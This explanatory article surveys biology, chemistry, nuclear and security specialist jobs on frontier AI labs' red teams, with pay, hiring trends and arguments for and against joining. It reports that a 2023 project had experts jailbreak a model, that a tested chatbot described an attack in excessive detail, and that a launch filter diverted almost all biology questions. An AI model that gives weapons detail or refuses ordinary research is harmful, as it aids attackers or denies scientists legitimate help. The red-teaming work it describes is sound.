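# Biology, chemistry, nuclear and security specialists in frontier AI labs' red teams: the jobs and the advice on taking them

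## What the jobs are and whom the labs hire

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Besides machine-learning researchers, they hire specialists trained mainly in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or computer security. These specialists try to find out whether a model could help someone cause mass harm, and help prevent such harm. Much of this work is called red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find the harm it could do or allow.

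The labs' job advertisements use several terms without defining them. A specialist usually starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and which steps would be hardest for them. The threat model guides the design of a dangerous-capability evaluation, a structured test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than with ordinary resources alone. Each lab's safety policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the lab requires stronger protections. A released model's safeguards against misuse are training, filters, monitoring, and action against the accounts of people who abuse it. Outside evaluators are government institutes, nonprofits or firms that test models they did not build. CBRN stands for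 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and some labs add an E for explosives.

### Why a chatbot company advertises for weapons experts

Anthropic feared that a chatbot might tell someone how to make a chemical or radioactive weapon, and it wanted an expert to make sure its guardrails would hold, according to a March 2026 BBC story reprinted by MyJoyOnline. Programmers are badly placed to check this, because it takes a specialist to tell whether an answer about a toxin is textbook science or the one thing an attacker lacked. In Axios' *Help wanted*, from July 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before a model goes live. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that biological attacks worried him most. He thought an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as one became widely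 possible, but he saw a serious risk of a major one within a few years, with casualties potentially in the millions.

The labs' own rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also create work. Once a company has promised to act when a model reaches a certain level of biological or chemical ability, somebody has to decide what that level looks like in practice. Anthropic included this task in an early 2025 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*. The person hired would draw on biosecurity research to set the level at which an AI capability becomes a concern.

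Most of this knowledge also has legitimate uses. In *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), a job posting first published on 21 August, Anthropic sought someone to distinguish weapons development from legitimate engineering that uses the same components, in terms clear enough for programmers to implement. Anthropic told Axios that it names the exact harm in its job titles to reach the right candidates. Some researchers doubt that anyone should entrust such material to AI systems at all.

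### Four kinds of job

The posts fall into four kinds by their main duty, and nearly all of them mix in some of the others.

Research on dangerous capabilities is the kind of work closest to laboratory science. Anthropic told applicants for its 2025 biosecurity post that on a given day they might retrain a model slightly to see whether it became superhuman at a test they had designed, work through a threat model with a national security expert, or brief a government. OpenAI's comparable post, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, is responsible for the scientific validity of the company's evaluations, which includes datasets, grading rules, guidance on thresholds, and keeping older tests current. Google DeepMind's *Chemist (FTC)*, a fixed-term post, devises tests of whether models give usable help with chemical weapons, then briefs the executives who decide on release. Google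 DeepMind compared the work in an earlier nuclear post to writing exams. In computer security, the tests are more like contests. A researcher in Anthropic's 2026 post, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, might set AI attackers against AI defenders in a network, or try a model on real bug bounties and compare its results with those of human experts.

OpenAI has a separate job for threat modelling, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, which covers biology, cyberattacks, attack planning and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. The threat modeller checks that the company's evaluations cover the severe risks, and works with the biology and cyber leads to estimate how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI wants deep experience of threat modelling or risk analysis, which may come from national security work, and a strong grasp of research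 on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It does not list a science degree among the requirements. The job pays $325,000 plus equity.

People in safeguards and enforcement write the rules on what a model may help with and act against users who break them. The best-known post of this kind is Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, who designs evaluations, threat models and ways to reduce misuse. Journalists noticed the post in March 2026, and Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) dated the LinkedIn version to about a week before 18 March, but Anthropic had posted a version on 13 January. Enforcement analysts deal with users more directly. Anthropic was advertising for one on radiological and nuclear harms in July 2026, and it told Axios that its safety analysts must be able to think like someone trying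 to evade detection. These jobs may change quickly, because Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

Some staff manage outside testers. OpenAI gives much of this work to its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, who runs its bio bounty, a programme that pays awards to outside researchers for what they find. The specialist recruits and vets the researchers, revises the challenge questions, and does the final review of biological risk before OpenAI pays anyone. The specialist also leads the company's own red teaming in biology.

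Most of these posts are in teams without "red team" in their names. OpenAI's biosafety red teamer works in Intelligence and Investigations, which looks for abuse of the company's products, while the researcher and the threat modeller belong to Preparedness, a safety research team. Google DeepMind places its chemist and its nuclear expert in Responsible Development and Innovation. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, but the company's conventional weapons post is in Safeguards, which sets and enforces limits on the use of Claude. Safeguards appears to have red teamers too, based on Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), first published on 10 July.

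Anthropic has moved its Frontier Red Team. Heaton (2025), writing from inside the team in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, described it as part of both the policy and the research organisations. On 11 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026), the company placed it in the new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, alongside two teams that study how people use AI and how AI affects the economy.

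### Eight advertisements compared

The terms on offer differ a good deal. The listings for OpenAI's biosafety post and Google DeepMind's chemist post are undated. The details of the nuclear post come from *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026), which described the listing on 20 October. Axios gave a salary range of $295,000 to $445,000 for OpenAI's biological and chemical risks researcher in July 2026, while The Jerusalem Post, following the BBC's report in March, put the top at $455,000.

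| Employer and date | Team | Field | Experience sought | Coding | Annual pay | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Frontier Red Team | Biosecurity | Master's or PhD in biology, or significant professional biology research | Python | $315,000–340,000 | No term stated |
| Anthropic, January and March 2026 | Misuse policy | Chemical weapons and explosives | PhD in chemistry or a related field; at least 5–8 years in chemical weapons or explosives defence | None reported | $245,000–285,000 | Permanent |
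| OpenAI, advertised March and July 2026 | Preparedness | Biological and chemical risks | Machine-learning research engineering or another relevant technical field | Yes; a research engineer's job | $295,000–445,000 | No term stated |
| OpenAI, undated | Intelligence and Investigations | Biosafety | At least 8 years of technical CBRN work | None; enough fluency to work with engineers | $158,400–320,000 plus equity | No term stated |
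| Google DeepMind, October 2026, as Wilkins reported | Responsible Development and Innovation | Nuclear | PhD or equivalent experience; past work with a US government laboratory | None reported; computational modelling preferred | $174,000–252,000 plus 15% bonus | None reported |
| Google DeepMind, undated | Responsible Development and Innovation | Chemistry | PhD in synthetic organic chemistry and two years' postdoctoral or equivalent work | None; computational chemistry tools preferred | $166,000–244,000 plus bonus and equity | 12 months |
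| Anthropic, 2026 | Frontier Red Team | Cybersecurity | Deep expertise in cybersecurity or security research | Python | $320,000–850,000 | No term stated |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Safeguards | Conventional weapons | Applied expertise in weapons systems, from a defence laboratory, agency or manufacturer | None; some machine learning preferred | $245,000–285,000 | No term stated |

Pay tracks engineering skill more closely than years in the field. OpenAI requires eight years of CBRN work for its biosafety specialist post, where the pay range starts at $158,400. That is little more than half the starting figure for its researcher post, which requires no biology. Anthropic's 2025 biosecurity scientist post required good Python and offered at least $30,000 more than the maximum for the chemical weapons policy post. Anthropic printed the same range of $320,000–850,000 on several Frontier Red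 Team advertisements for quite different work, so the top of the cyber range is a poor guide to what a security specialist would get. Equity makes pay harder still to compare, because it can be worth a great deal and none of the advertisements gives a figure for it.

A twelve-month contract is a lot to ask of a chemist with a permanent post elsewhere. Google DeepMind's earlier nuclear engineer post ran for two years, which is only somewhat better. A job with no end date may not be secure either. OpenAI describes its *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* job as at-will employment, which either side can generally end at any time.

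Location, immigration status and secrecy rules also limit who can take these jobs. Anthropic hires for the cyber post only in San Francisco, and new staff must move there before they start, while OpenAI's biosafety specialist can work remotely within the United States. Because of export controls, OpenAI restricts its biological and chemical risks post to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Specialists from weapons programmes cannot use classified knowledge in a company's tests. Google DeepMind therefore prefers nuclear candidates who can build evaluations from related open science, so that the result is demonstrably unclassified, and Anthropic requires its conventional weapons manager to use only open sources. For the chemist post, Google DeepMind counts classified or internal reports in place of journal papers, which helps people whose best work is unpublished.

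### Specialists or machine-learning researchers

For its biological and chemical risks researcher, OpenAI wanted "exceptional research engineers" with experience in machine learning or another technical field relevant to AI risk. It did not mention a degree in biology or chemistry, even among the desirable extras. Its cybersecurity researcher, on $380,000 to $500,000, must know deep learning and how to train large language models, while a background in security is only "nice to have". Press coverage has left a different impression, that the labs want weapons scientists rather than machine-learning researchers. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) presented OpenAI's biological and chemical risks post as similar to Anthropic's chemical weapons post, and Cyber Daily reported that both companies were looking for chemical weapons experts.

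Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wanted scientific and programming skills, often in one person. For its 2025 biosecurity job, it sought applicants with a biology degree or real research experience who could write clean, well-documented Python. In the same advertisement, Anthropic invited machine-learning researchers who had built AI tools for chemistry or biology, and told readers not to rule themselves out if they fitted none of the descriptions. Heaton, recruiting for the team in February 2025, addressed "AI researchers and engineers". He thought building and running evaluations would best suit generalist engineers, who would work with experts in each field inside and outside the company.

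Field knowledge comes first in the policy and enforcement posts. Anthropic requires weapons expertise for its conventional weapons manager post and lists an understanding of machine learning only as a preference. Google DeepMind's requirements for its chemist are similar. It also hires research engineers to build and run CBRN evaluations with subject specialists, and other engineers to red-team its models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse. So the labs hire for field knowledge rather than machine learning skill in safeguards policy, in enforcement and for Google DeepMind's subject expert posts. This is not true of OpenAI's Preparedness researchers and only half true of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. A biologist who has never programmed has a fair chance at the posts where field knowledge comes first and a poor chance at the rest.

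### What the Frontier Red Team hired for in 2026

In February 2025 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had sub-teams for autonomy (what AI systems can do on their own), biosecurity and cybersecurity, and Heaton linked to two job openings in biosecurity. A job advertisement from about that time, *Research Team Lead, Frontier Red Team*, described the research staff as experts in cybersecurity, autonomy, biology and national security.

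By 2026 the team's stated focus had changed. Anthropic's advertisements described work on self-improving, highly autonomous AI systems, especially those with "cyberphysical" abilities, meaning that they can act on machines and networks. Besides the cyber researcher, the posts that fit this description included *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, for software engineers who build AI agents and connect Claude to robots, and *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Hardware Lead)*. Anthropic also advertised for a *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* to study how AI systems affect business, power and social life, with less attention to "acute catastrophic risks". None of these jobs is for a biologist or a chemist as such.

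In *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2026), a job posted on 15 July with pay of $485,000 to $690,000, Anthropic then announced a new cyber team with "the highest priority" inside the Frontier Red Team. It said that the skill of Mythos, a Claude model, at finding software flaws had convinced it that AI would change computer security dramatically. In March, SiliconANGLE had already described the whole red team as the unit that studies cybersecurity risks.

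The team's recruitment has moved towards cyber and autonomy. It is harder to tell whether its research has moved as far, because a fully staffed biosecurity group would have no reason to advertise. Anthropic still lists biosecurity among the subjects of the team's blog. The distinction made little difference to a biologist or chemist looking for work in late 2026, because the suitable openings at Anthropic were in safeguards and policy, and the closest match to the old biosecurity post was at another company.

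### Openings, hires and recruits from intelligence agencies

Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July 2026 for people who would prevent misuse of its models, at salaries mostly in the middle to upper $200,000s. Some were for analysts of financial scams and cybercrime rather than weapons specialists. The count does not show how many of the openings the company filled. People often mistake an advertised job for a hire. In March, Semafor reported in a headline that Anthropic "hires" an explosives expert when the company had only begun to look for one.

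A similar number that circulated in November 2026 instead counts counterintelligence hires, who protect the company from spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic had hired 33 of them so far that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. The figures come from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, by way of Reuters, and most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. Anthropic had also warned investors about job applicants with false identities.

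That work does not include testing models for dangerous capabilities, though the employers are the same and the candidates may have similar backgrounds. A former intelligence officer could apply for either kind of job. OpenAI counts intelligence analysis and casework on malicious actors as useful experience for its biosafety red teamer, provided the candidate also has the eight years in CBRN.

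## The case for moving to a lab

Frontier labs have plenty of staff who can train a model, but people who urge specialists to join argue that the labs have too few who know what it takes to grow a dangerous virus or break into a well-defended network. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, said in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix."

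The knowledge also takes years to acquire. SecureBio, an outside evaluator that specialises in biology, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that the years of training a biological attack requires have kept the pool of potential attackers small. For the same reason, few people can tell when a model has taken over part of the expert's job. A lab that releases several models a year doesn't have time to train its own virologists between releases.

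### What a specialist adds at each stage of a test

No lab seems to have compared versions of the same test built with and without specialists in published work, so any account of what a machine-learning researcher would miss is partly guesswork. The stages are well documented.

A test begins with a threat model. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes working with experts to establish which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate the model's answers must be before they matter. Causing harm often takes many correct pieces in a row, so one alarming paragraph is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A machine-learning researcher working alone would probably collect such paragraphs, because they are easy to find. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of SecureBio tests for AI agents, recommends basing threat models on past bioterrorist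 attempts as well as on new technology, and few programmers know that history.

Then the testers look for the step that stops most would-be attackers. A model that helps only with things a determined person could already do adds little danger, however expert it sounds. The step depends on the attacker. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told The New York Times that experienced actors have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could make a virus at all, and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. Someone who knew the subject only from papers would probably misjudge both cases, because papers leave out much of what goes wrong in experiments. Once testers have identified a barrier, they can check whether AI can help an attacker get past it. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research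 organisation, noted that biological design software usually takes expertise to operate, and then tested whether seven AI agents could choose the right tool for a given task.

Evaluation tasks have to measure help with the difficult step, which textbook questions don't do. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix complex laboratory procedures, often from images. Its writers tried to exclude anything a web search could answer. Telling harmful work from ordinary work is just as hard. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) measures whether AI agents refuse dangerous biology tasks and accept legitimate ones. Fourteen subject experts wrote its 107 tasks and had them reviewed internally for accuracy. For each of the 61 legitimate tasks, they cited a published work to which the task would have been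 relevant. An engineer could build the software around those tasks but would struggle to say which of two similar requests belongs in a normal laboratory.

A model's test score needs a human score for comparison. Epoch AI reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions from their own sub-areas. A score that low could reflect hard questions or bad ones, and it takes somebody in the field to tell which. In an uplift test, the natural comparison is with the internet, since an attacker already has it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test that randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Labs can buy help with collecting human scores, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists expert baselines among the work it delivered to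 them.

Grading is probably where a lab can least do without a specialist, because a plan can read well and still fail in practice. In the planning trials reported in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), biodefence experts marked each plan against a detailed scoring guide and counted its "critical failures". OpenAI has automated some of the grading. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it wrote questions and scoring guides with Gryphon Scientific, which has national security experience of dangerous agents, and used a model as the grader. It then compared the model's marks with those of a trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted the guide. This is efficient, but any mistake the expert made would carry through to every later score.

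Experts also disagree about what counts as a usable answer. Esvelt thought a biologist could fairly easily turn one of Claude's answers into something harmful to people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied in The New York Times that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. Another scientist judged an 8,000-word answer from a Google model partly wrong but still a significant help to somebody with bad intentions, a risk that a grader who only counted errors would have missed.

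Finally, someone has to advise on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. A machine-learning researcher would tend to look at the trend in the scores, which leave out access to materials, hands-on skill and an attacker's persistence. Scores alone can't settle the question, so the company depends on people to interpret the evidence, especially when it is unclear. Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model had reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

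### Anthropic's biology project of 2023

Over the first half of 2023, Anthropic tried out most of this process. It spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, about a month of full-time work for one person. The experts learned to converse with the model and to jailbreak it (get round its refusals with specially worded prompts), then assessed how well it could supply harmful biological information. They used a secure private interface without the monitoring that covered Anthropic's public products. The company developed quantitative tests alongside the experts.

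The model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied, but not in all, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought the help to an attacker was probably small but growing fast, and that the risk could become real within two to three years. It changed its training to help the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. It also added filters that made it harder for an attacker to extract the long chains of expert information needed for a weapon. Both changes went into the public model.

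By Anthropic's own account, the forecast was about right. Roughly two years later, the company turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic scientific training. But Anthropic both made the forecast and judged the outcome, and it kept the detailed findings secret.

The project suggests that labs need specialists' help, but it gives less reason to think the specialists must be employees. The experts appear to have been outside partners, and when Anthropic advertised for its new red team at the end of the project, it asked for technical researchers who could build prototypes quickly. The work has since grown. OpenAI told TIME in April 2025 that it had run a thousand-hour red-teaming campaign for its biological safeguards (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*). Work on that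 scale gives a company more reason to employ specialists directly.

### The advice to security professionals

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that recommends careers by their effect on the world, gives the plainest advice to move in its 2026 review *AI security*. It argues that security professionals can learn what they need to know about AI alone or on the job, because most of it is conceptual, while AI researchers take longer to learn security. Security depends on a habit of looking for ways a system could fail, which takes time and practice to develop. According to the review, most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, and some don't notice when their ideas repeat existing work. 80,000 Hours therefore advises experienced people to start applying now and treat further training as optional. It thinks employers may hire them sooner than they expect.

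The review covers many kinds of work besides evaluating a new model's hacking ability, including protecting models from theft, containing AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and checking whether countries comply with agreements on AI. 80,000 Hours finds the greatest demand in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for the rare people who know both security and modern machine learning. A penetration tester who wants to evaluate models may therefore find the shortage less severe there, although the review lists red teaming and threat modelling among especially valuable skills. It also warns that the work may become outdated quickly, and that colleagues may know too little about security to give much feedback.

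### Biology, chemistry and nuclear science

The part about learning carries over well, because a virologist can learn how a language model behaves much faster than a programmer can learn why a cell culture died. But the part about demand doesn't apply to biologists and chemists. A security engineer who leaves a lab can find work at almost any large company, while a biologist who wants to test AI models has only a handful of labs, some government institutes and a few outside evaluators to choose from. A chemist has even fewer openings. "Apply now" is still sensible advice for both, since applying takes little effort, but it would be rash to resign first.

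Specialists' knowledge may also be less scarce than they think. Seth Donoughe was a research biologist for 16 years before he led SecureBio's AI group. In his July 2026 farewell essay, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, he wrote that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it is to write down what they know. If he is right, a lab could get much of what it needs from experts through short contracts. He also argues that once models outperform the best scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers for a test. His group is turning to tasks whose answers come from new experiments, which still need biologists, though perhaps not the same ones.

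Nuclear science is the hardest case because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so Anthropic turned to the government. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, red-teamed Claude for a year in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons questions from those about energy, medicine or policy, at a level of classification the company could receive. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations, and the agency checked its results on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions with no false alarms, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

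Anthropic found bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company harder than the engineering. A nuclear specialist could be useful at either. Someone with a security clearance at a national laboratory may well do more by staying, because they can use everything they know there. The company suits someone who can work from a list of warning signs without seeing the secrets behind it.

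### Access, influence and career capital

Lab staff can study a model before release and with its safeguards off, so they can find capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of large models, wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that he joined Anthropic mainly to influence the design of models before they were deployed. Outsiders can also get early access. SecureBio has performed several pre-release assessments, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An employee's main advantage is being able to return to a model throughout its development, while an outsider may have access only for the length of a contract.

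An outsider's influence can also be slight. In 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, to test a chatbot before release, and it described an attack in more detail than he had thought to ask for. The company then added some safeguards, but Relman told The New York Times that he found them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company. An employee could have kept arguing for stronger safeguards, though perhaps without success. For some staff, pursuing their findings is part of the job. OpenAI, for example, expects its biosafety red teamer to turn good findings into follow-up work with its policy, legal and safety teams.

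Specialists also help decide what a filter blocks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company and cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Dangerous biology is hard to separate from medical research. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A specialist who misjudges what to block either helps an attacker or delays medical research. Even after the rewrite, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology. Enforcement requires the same judgement. In September 2026, the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, according to CBS News'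 *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

Career capital means the skills, contacts and reputation that make later jobs easier to get. 80,000 Hours describes AI security as a small field where organisations share offices and write papers together, so people quickly hear about good work. Biologists can build a reputation without joining an AI lab. Donoughe, for example, was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago in February 2024. By July 2026 he had run SecureBio's AI group and was leaving for RAND to work on emergency preparedness.

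### Accounts from people who made the move

First-hand accounts by biologists, chemists or nuclear scientists who joined a lab's staff are hard to find, which is a real weakness in the case for following them. The fullest account by a security specialist is from Carlini, who already had experience in AI. He left Google after seven years because its AI leadership had made it harder to publish security research. He also considered starting a nonprofit or becoming a professor. He chose Anthropic partly because he could leave after two months without much disruption to anyone else, whereas either alternative would have committed him for two or three years.

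Before accepting, he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers. Other specialists would do well to do the same. He still advised against trusting any company completely, and he admitted that he had received assurances about his research that others might not get. He planned to stay for a year but seems to have stayed longer, since Anthropic later named him as a possible mentor for research fellows starting in May and July 2026.

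Heaton, an engineer on the Frontier Red Team, called it "the best and weirdest job I've ever had". He said he split his time between building reliable systems and thinking hard about strange questions, such as what it would take for a model to copy itself. He had two children, worked from London on a schedule he liked, and went to San Francisco a couple of times a year. He was recruiting at the time, so he was unlikely to mention drawbacks. Relman, who did testing as a contractor, was so shaken by one session that he went for a walk to clear his head.

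Donoughe's account is the closest to a biologist's view from inside a lab, though it describes an evaluator. He was not happy that AI might do all the intellectual work of scientists, but he thought biologists who dismissed the prospect would have no say in what followed. His colleague Ben Mueller compared the group's early days to building a plane during take-off, and praised the staff for resisting the temptation to join a biotech or AI firm "in pursuit of riches".

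### How to prepare

For experienced security professionals who want to explore the field before moving, 80,000 Hours suggests a week-long AI security bootcamp, a conference such as the AI Security Forum, or BlueDot Impact's course on AGI strategy. It also recommends a call with its advisers or with Heron, which runs a research fellowship for professionals. The funder Coefficient Giving offers money for career transitions, which may help someone with a mortgage more than any course would.

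Anthropic's AI security fellowship is the most direct of these routes into a lab. Anthropic pays US fellows $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, and says that over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer. Fellows work mainly with publicly available models, so they don't get the early access that draws people to the labs. They must be fluent in Python and already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Anthropic also asks for a background in computing, mathematics, physics, security or a related field, which leaves out most biologists and chemists.

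Biologists can consider MATS, a research fellowship with a SecureBio stream on AI evaluations. Jasper Götting, who belongs to the stream and directs SecureBio's AI group, earned a doctorate in virology and worked on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light before he moved into AI. But 80,000 Hours lists MATS as an option for people early in their careers, and a mid-career scientist may find it a step down. Writing test questions could be a better start. Mueller wrote that SecureBio has a large network of subject experts who contribute to its tests. A specialist could try that work before giving up a permanent post.

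## The case for staying out or working elsewhere

### Helping a company that speeds up a dangerous technology

80,000 Hours urges security professionals to move into AI, but it is much more hesitant about the companies that build the models. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the recommendation "it's complicated". Frontier labs are trying to build very powerful general systems, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. Most of their staff speed up this work, whether by training models, selling them or raising money, which leaves less time to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours therefore advises against most lab jobs, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to want the company to succeed.

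It makes an exception for jobs that target a catastrophic risk, such as threat modelling, writing safety policies and protecting models from theft. It argues that people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer increases it overall. Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon seems to belong in the same group. Such work has commercial value too. The experts who helped Anthropic narrow Fable 5's biology filter also made the model more useful to paying customers. But Anthropic had already released Fable 5 with a cruder filter, so their work probably changed what the model would answer but not when it was released. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies nudging applicants for risk-reducing jobs towards other roles, so a specialist should check the duties again before signing.

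80,000 Hours rejects the argument that none of this matters because a lab can always hire someone else. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the runner-up, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, so one more person means more work done. The same reasoning supports taking a job where the work is beneficial, especially one that few other people could fill.

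80,000 Hours last substantially updated this advice in August 2024. It drew on three surveys of people it considers experts, and warned that the advice might date quickly. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a capability threshold. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) reports that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and replaced it with public goals that it calls non-binding. A specialist who finds that a model has crossed a threshold now has less to hold the company to. Anthropic argues that a lab that stops alone gives up its market position and eventually its influence over the technology, but this argument would excuse almost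 any company in a race. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sofi quotes, replied that by the same logic Anthropic should be pushing for stronger regulation. The revised policy did add regular risk reports and outside expert review in high-risk cases, so more people may see a specialist's findings.

### Money, colleagues and the freedom to speak

Someone who joins a lab to keep it honest may find that harder after a year or two. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that staff can change their minds because of who they spend time with rather than because of good arguments. Colleagues mostly believe in what the company is doing, so their views are a biased sample. Pay packages often reward people for staying, and some people stay after they think they should have left.

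Equity gives an employer more leverage than salary does. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff often depend on sales that the company controls. Until May 2024, OpenAI used money to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, putting at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns.

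Other kinds of pressure are harder to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and that uncertainty could discourage other employees from speaking up.

The law has improved since Kokotajlo left. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, lets any employee report a breach of its rules to the authorities. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no law. Most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Biologists, chemists and nuclear scientists are in a fairly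 strong position, because the statute (reproduced on FindLaw) lists expert-level help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the catastrophic risks. Security specialists have weaker cover, because the statute includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A warning that criminals could direct a model to attack a company might not count.

The law would protect even a biologist only if the reported danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the law as banning confidentiality agreements that would stop employees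 from speaking publicly. The Institute for Law & AI lists narrower channels for protected reports: the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It would be safer for a specialist to rely on the narrower reading and consult a lawyer before talking to a journalist.

Congress has been considering wider protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees who disclose a failure to respond to a substantial danger, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill, which was still pending in August 2026, has no fifty-person threshold. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warned in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators who test models under contract. In June 2026, its sponsors had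 already proposed similar protections that would cover contractors in the annual defence bill. Unpaid testers would still have no protection, and Sayidali and colleagues think a court might not treat the loss of equity as retaliation.

A specialist can reduce some of this pressure. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping savings and friends outside the company, and being ready to resign. A specialist can also read the equity and exit terms before accepting an offer, while it is still easy to refuse. Staying outside doesn't guarantee independence either. Relman's confidentiality agreement still binds him, and a lab can cut off an outside tester whose findings it dislikes. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, so in California a lab's own biologist can report a danger more safely than a consultant with the same finding.

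### Weapons work without a treaty

When the BBC asked technology researcher Stephanie Hare in March 2026 about Anthropic's job for a chemical weapons expert, she objected that no international treaty or other regulation covered this kind of work and that it was happening "out of sight", according to B2B News' *Anthropic hires weapons expert to block AI misuse* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported a related worry, that attempts to harden a model against weapons questions may expose it to more weapons data during training and testing.

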